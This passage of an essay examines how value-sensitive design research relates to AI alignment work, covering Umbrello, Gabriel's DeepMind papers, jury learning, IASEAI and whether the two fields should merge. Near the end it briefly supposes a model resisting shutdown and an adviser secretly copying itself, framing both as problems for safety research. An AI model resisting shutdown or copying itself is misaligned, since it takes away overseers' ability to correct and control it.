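Umbrello's 2019 paper appeared in a special issue on artificial superintelligence, although he deliberately avoided discussing superintelligence in depth. He asked whether groups with different interests in AI share values that could help them coordinate. He read 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies to a House of Lords committee on AI, working both from values down to requirements and from proposed requirements up to values. He found twelve shared values, of which transparency had the most support, in 146 reports, followed by control and privacy.

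People who agree that AI should be transparent can still disagree about what to build. One witness, the law professor Chris Reed, distinguished between explaining a system's decisions before anyone uses it and working them out afterwards by testing. Requiring the first kind of transparency would rule out many more systems than requiring the second. Umbrello acknowledged that the witnesses were experts and did not represent everyone AI affects, and that he had left out VSD's technical investigations. His paper presented a VSD method to safety readers but gave them little they could use to train a model.

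Umbrello and van de Poel went further two years later and changed VSD itself. In their example, a tax department trains a neural network to pick out returns that may be fraudulent. A traditional VSD team would forbid the use of ethnicity, and of postcodes that stand in for it. The network could still learn a biased rule from past decisions by officials, or develop one that nobody foresaw and nobody can easily find by inspecting it. They therefore proposed three changes:

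- Add seven principles for AI as norms in the values hierarchy. One of them is to release a system in small steps and keep testing it.
- Distinguish values a design must respect, such as privacy, from values it should promote, for which they use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals.
- Continue the VSD process throughout the system's life, so that designers can spot unintended effects and redesign it.

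A safety researcher would agree with much of this, but the seven principles came from *How to Design AI for Social Good* (2020), which drew on 27 projects. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues wrote it while working on digital ethics at Oxford, so the ideas that entered VSD here came from AI ethics. Ganapini (2021) published a summary of the paper under the same title three months before she joined the panel with Friedman, so at least one panellist knew these arguments.

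VSD researchers have adopted the safety community's vocabulary more readily than its methods. *Value Sensitive Design to Achieve the UN SDGs with AI*, a paper on care robots, recommends ordinary VSD practice, combining a fixed list of values with consultation, but describes the aim as making "AI alignment robust and holistic".

### Philosophy at DeepMind

Ideas have also moved toward the labs, mostly through philosophers. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), then at DeepMind, argued against what he called the "simple thesis", that engineers can first solve the technical problem and later load whatever values people choose. He thought the technique engineers use might limit which values they can load. Reinforcement learning maximises a reward, so it suits moral theories that tell people to maximise some good. It suits rights less well, since a right is supposed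 to hold even when violating it would produce more good overall.

Suppose the city decides that every home has a right to a minimum temperature. An adviser that maximises one overall score will still trade warmth against cost. Its developers could add the right as a fixed limit, but Gabriel noted that the most promising methods required developers to specify such limits completely in advance, and that systems tended to respect the limits only approximately.

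Learning values from people does not avoid the choice of values either, because someone still has to decide whose behaviour to learn from. Gabriel concluded that the main task was to find principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. His technical argument is partly outdated, because he thought that understanding moral reasons was well beyond most AI systems, and language models can now discuss such reasons fluently. But they may not reliably act on those reasons, so his doubt about rights still has some force.

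*The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) is the clearest example of ideas from value-sensitive design being applied to alignment. They quoted Friedman and Hendry's definition of value, recommended stakeholder analysis and citizen consultation, and urged technologists to ask early whether to develop a technology at all. They observed that alignment research mostly considered one person and one machine, and called for "social value alignment" with principles that the people affected widely endorse.

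Gabriel and Ghazavi treated AI as different from other technologies. One can ask whether a car's designer showed compassion for its passengers, but with an AI system one can also ask whether the system itself behaves compassionately. They thought AI systems were best understood as having goals and intentions, though they left open whether such systems really have them. This view is hard to reconcile with Friedman and Kahn's 1992 paper, which denied that computers have intentions, yet Gabriel and Ghazavi cited that paper as proof that VSD had dealt with AI from the start. The chapter does not discuss this disagreement. For existing work on social value alignment, it points readers to the fairness and accountability community instead of VSD.

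Interest in participation continued at DeepMind. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report Gabriel helped lead, says that an AI system works well when it responds to the needs of both its users and society. It also describes efforts to draw up principles with representative samples of the public or with the communities most affected. The report presents fairer processes as a hope for the future, so it is weak evidence that training had already changed.

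### Alignment in both directions

*Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) starts from human-computer interaction, VSD's own field. Shen, Knearem and colleagues, who came from universities, Google, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, reviewed over 400 papers from human-computer interaction, natural language processing and machine learning. They argued that most alignment research treats alignment as a one-way, static process. Their framework adds "aligning humans to AI", which means helping people understand, criticise, work with and adapt to AI systems. Like VSD researchers, they include indirect stakeholders.

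Hybrid intelligence researchers would recognise the two-way process. One risk is that tenants "adapt" by getting used to an adviser that treats them badly. The framework guards against this only if tenants' criticism can change the system.

The idea has reached the main machine learning conferences. Hua Shen, who led the review, gave the 2025 tutorial at NeurIPS with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and two researchers with OpenAI affiliations, Adam Kalai and Mitchell Gordon. Gordon presented "jury learning", a way to make the choice of raters explicit. To decide whether a comment is toxic, for example, a developer chooses what kinds of people should sit on a jury. The model predicts how individual raters with those characteristics would vote, and repeats this with many randomly drawn juries to get a stable result. In a trial, the juries that participants chose changed 14% of a standard model's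 classifications. Gordon said that every dataset already has an implicit jury. But a developer can only choose jurors from people in the dataset, so if no tenants have rated anything, the city can't put tenants on its jury.

The paper by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues against treating preferences as values is the most technical example of philosophy being used in alignment research. Labs have since relied more on written principles for how an assistant should behave. These principles partly resemble the negotiated standards the paper proposes for each AI system's role, but the resemblance doesn't show that the paper influenced the labs.

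No lab seems to have credited VSD with a change in how it trains or tests models. The closest case is OpenAI's collection of public input on its Model Spec, which Gordon also presented in the tutorial by Shen and colleagues. Any contribution from design research probably came through people who changed jobs or worked in both communities. Gordon first presented jury learning at a human-computer interaction conference. *Beyond Safety*, a 2022 talk by Fiannaca, Bennett and colleagues, called for a value-sensitive approach to AI. Meredith Ringel Morris, who co-wrote it, was at Google DeepMind by the time of the 2024 review. Friedman also presented VSD directly to language researchers in a 2022 keynote in Seattle, *Shaping Technology with Moral Imagination*, a few months before ChatGPT was released.

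### An association for safety and ethics

The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a more permanent attempt to bring groups together. Russell chaired its steering committee from May 2024, and it became a non-profit that November, according to the CDAC Network, one of its affiliates. It held its first conference at the OECD in Paris in February 2025 and issued a ten-point call to action, according to the Center for AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025). The second conference, at UNESCO's Paris headquarters in 2026, drew more than 800 researchers from 65 countries, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

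A good part of IASEAI's funding comes from the safety side. The Future of Life Institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) lists a grant of $1.85 million, and the institute added $1.95 million in July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, 2026). IASEAI's affiliates are more varied. They include Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, and the head of the CDAC Network chairs a working group on transparency and the "right to know".

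Value-sensitive design is harder to find. The Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris* describes a 2026 session on AI, human values and social norms, where speakers presented work on human rights, democratic values and AI governance. These subjects overlap with responsible innovation, but cataloguing legal rights is different from using a design method. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite the association as a sign that safety and ethics researchers are already building connections. They also warn that groups can attend the same conference but hold parallel sessions without engaging with each other's work, and a list of speakers can't show whether that happened in Paris.

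The European doctoral programme alignAI trains researchers who might later work in both communities. It held a panel in Munich that, according to IEAI's *alignAI panel discussion*, treated value alignment as a task for society as well as for engineers. The Partnership on AI, which mainly connects companies with civil society, has a European steering committee that includes a policy lead from OpenAI.

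### Exchanges leave records and silence does not

Any collection of exchanges makes contact look more common than it is, because workshops leave programmes and announcements, while safety teams don't report that they finished a project without consulting a VSD researcher. Organisers also have reason to describe their meetings as productive, especially to funders. A few people account for much of the record. Klenk was involved in both Delft meetings, Christian spoke at both, and Van de Poel and Gabriel each appear several times. This fits the finding that very few papers seriously try to bridge safety and ethics.

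The record can also understate contact, because informal conversations in labs go undocumented. A fairer test would start with occasions when contact would have been useful, such as every public consultation by an AI lab over five years, and check how often the lab involved anyone with experience in value-sensitive design.

### Should the two communities merge?

The argument for merging the two communities is that each has expertise the other lacks. VSD researchers can identify the tenants whom an energy adviser affects, but they can't reliably make a learning system respect what those tenants value. Safety researchers know more about training and testing such a system and less about choosing its aims. Separate communities may also reinvent each other's ideas and overlook problems that neither sees as its own.

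Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, writing about AI ethics rather than value-sensitive design, distinguish between joining communities, reconciling worldviews, and working on shared problems. They recommend the third and expect it to bring people together over time. This work would include structured debates, joint attempts to make a system fail, and jointly designed evaluations, and it wouldn't require anyone to settle how likely human extinction is.

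The case for separate agendas is that specialists usually get more done. Someone studying whether a model will resist shutdown and someone designing hospital records don't need each other's theories. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh grant that coexistence can help hold a coalition together. VSD is also a much smaller and poorer field, so a merger might reduce it to a consultation service for AI companies. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn of something similar, in which one group uses the other's concerns as cover without changing its own methods. And if advanced AI is only a few years away, safety researchers may feel they can't wait for a long consultation.

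The disagreement depends largely on Gabriel's "simple thesis" that engineers can build a system first and give it any values later. If the thesis is true, the division of labour is sensible. But if engineers' methods limit which values a system can hold, people who study values have to be involved when engineers choose those methods. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's success in training models on a written constitution suggests that developers could replace the document with another and keep much of the technique. Standard reward models, which reduce everyone's preferences to one score, are evidence against the thesis.

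The answer therefore probably depends on the problem. Safety researchers don't need to ask tenants what they value to work out how to stop the city's adviser from secretly copying itself. Deciding how the adviser should combine the tenants' conflicting answers requires a position on fairness, and that problem is a sensible place for the two communities to start working together.
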